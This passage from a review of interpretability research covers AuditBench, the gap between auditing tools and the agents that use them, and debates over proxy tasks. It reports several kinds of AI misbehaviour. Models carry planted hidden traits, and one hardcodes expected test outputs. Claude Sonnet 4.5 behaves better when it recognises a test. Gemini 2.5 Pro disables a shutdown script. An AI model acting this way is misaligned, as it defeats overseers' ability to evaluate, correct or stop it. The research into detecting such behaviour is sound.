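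On average, five tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the trait from documents and had only the milder training against confessing. On models with the harsher training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

A tool can be valuable for a few traits even if its average doesn't show it. In one model with a bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But two of the tools that used an assistant model succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues had also tuned their tools on 12 models that included this one, so an SAE may help less with a trait nobody had anticipated.

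### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which revealed useful evidence when tested on their own often failed to help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three problems.

One is that the investigator made poor use of its tools. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the start of the model's response, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

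The second is distraction. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who had only the chat, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found the excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri. But they found a concern for animals so strong that the model withholds information in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without Petri. Steering towards honesty harmed the results more, because the steered models admitted to misbehaviour that they did not engage in.

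The third problem is turning evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a good clue, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. Someone who already knew about the cheating would have rated those features as informative, so testing a tool in isolation can make it look more useful than it is.

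In Guo and colleagues' audit of a toxic language model, the language model acting as auditor similarly used only part of the information in the SAE features. A more capable agent might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve, and the agent they used is no longer close to the best available.

Better tools may also narrow it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in ordinary prose and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Investigators can read the description directly instead of interpreting a list of features. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing that model's training data. The training rewards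 accurate reconstruction, as an SAE's does, so it does not guarantee that a description is true. The researchers therefore used independent methods to check the tool's findings in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, including cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

The AuditBench results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the trait. Text completion with an assistant model succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. On models that were trained on conversations and given the harsher training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools made the investigator do worse. Text completion is an obvious way to uncover a trait learned from documents, but a fault that arose by accident would have no documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues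 acknowledge that nobody knows which of their models most resembles a future model with a fault that wasn't planted, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of models.

### The pragmatic position

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why they gave up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. They had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, judging progress by how accurately a given number of features reconstructed the activations. Looking back, they could not tell what a lower reconstruction error meant for their goals, and they learned much more from tests such as the one on harmful intent.

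They now recommend starting a project from a safety goal and a proxy task, something measurable today that tracks progress towards the goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. They advise trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and developing complicated ones only if those fail. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, they want evidence from a task, but the person using the method is usually a researcher, and the task need not involve explaining anything to anyone.

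Their main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted the steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They did this without understanding in any detail how the model recognised tests.

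In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers concluded from the model's written reasoning that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This intervention on the input was more informative than scoring each word of the original prompt would have been, because it tested the suspected cause directly.

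*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) similarly reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to explain a network's whole mechanism, and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team works on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

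Lindsey's reasons also show a limit to starting with simple methods. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Reading the written reasoning explained Gemini's behaviour, but it would fail on a model that did not write down the relevant thoughts. Lindsey therefore thinks it is more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly.

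The two teams differ somewhat on when to introduce a task. Google DeepMind reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and worries about focusing on them too early. In the Sonnet work, the researchers started by asking what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use.

### Whether success on a task carries over

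Joshi and colleagues object that a method's success on a proxy task is informative only if whatever produced it will also be present in the cases that matter. If two internal explanations account equally well for the success, but one implies that the method will fail on the real problem, the success gives no reason to expect the method to work there. They want researchers to state which alternative explanations the evidence rules out, a requirement called identifiability. Their examples include edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and steering vectors that behave differently on unfamiliar prompts.

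Google DeepMind notes that in the Sonnet audit, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not bring out the misbehaviour. A researcher who measured only what the model said would have rated all these vectors as equally successful. The one vector that did bring out misbehaviour may have removed the model's awareness of being tested, or it may simply have made the model behave worse. The 8% measures the model's true tendencies only in the first case. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty, and the honesty vectors in AuditBench did have one, since they produced false confessions.

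The evidence from SAE probes supports Joshi and colleagues less well than they suggest. They say these probes failed on unfamiliar data because the training data did not identify which features should generalise. But nothing guaranteed that the linear probe had identified the right direction either, and it generalised almost perfectly to new jailbreaks. Because their theory explains only the failures, it does not help anyone choose between the two probes in advance. The researchers found out which was better by testing both on unfamiliar prompts, as the pragmatic position recommends.

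The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Both want predictions about what will happen when someone intervenes, and neither accepts a low reconstruction error or a plausible description of a feature as evidence that an SAE has found something real. Google DeepMind also warns that a method can fit its proxy task too closely, for example a lie detector that only catches models which openly write that they are about to lie. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a sympathetic review, considers this the main risk of the whole approach. A team like Lindsey's, which investigates why a model attacked a real computer system or tried to hide a forbidden action, is asking a causal question about a single event, and it cannot answer that question by showing that its method did well on a benchmark.

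Researchers still disagree about whether theory about identification can predict which methods will carry over, beyond what they could learn by testing on a second set of unfamiliar cases. Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts, could be used to test this. If the data vary those concepts separately, a theorem guarantees that the method recovers each one, though not its order or scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, the theorem predicts that the method will mix them.

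Researchers could compare this method with ordinary SAEs and linear probes, choosing versions that do equally well on a proxy task. They would write down which methods the theory predicts will fail when conditions change in a particular way, then make that change. The harmful-intent task is too easy for this, because a linear probe already solves it, but the models in AuditBench are hard enough and differ in known ways. A team could develop its tools on models trained on documents, then try them on models trained on conversations. If the theory predicted which tools would keep working more accurately than a small trial on a few of the new models, the extra effort of establishing identification would be justified. If the trial did as well, researchers could rely on varied tests wherever they can obtain realistic cases, but they would still need the theory for faults in future models, which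 they cannot yet test.
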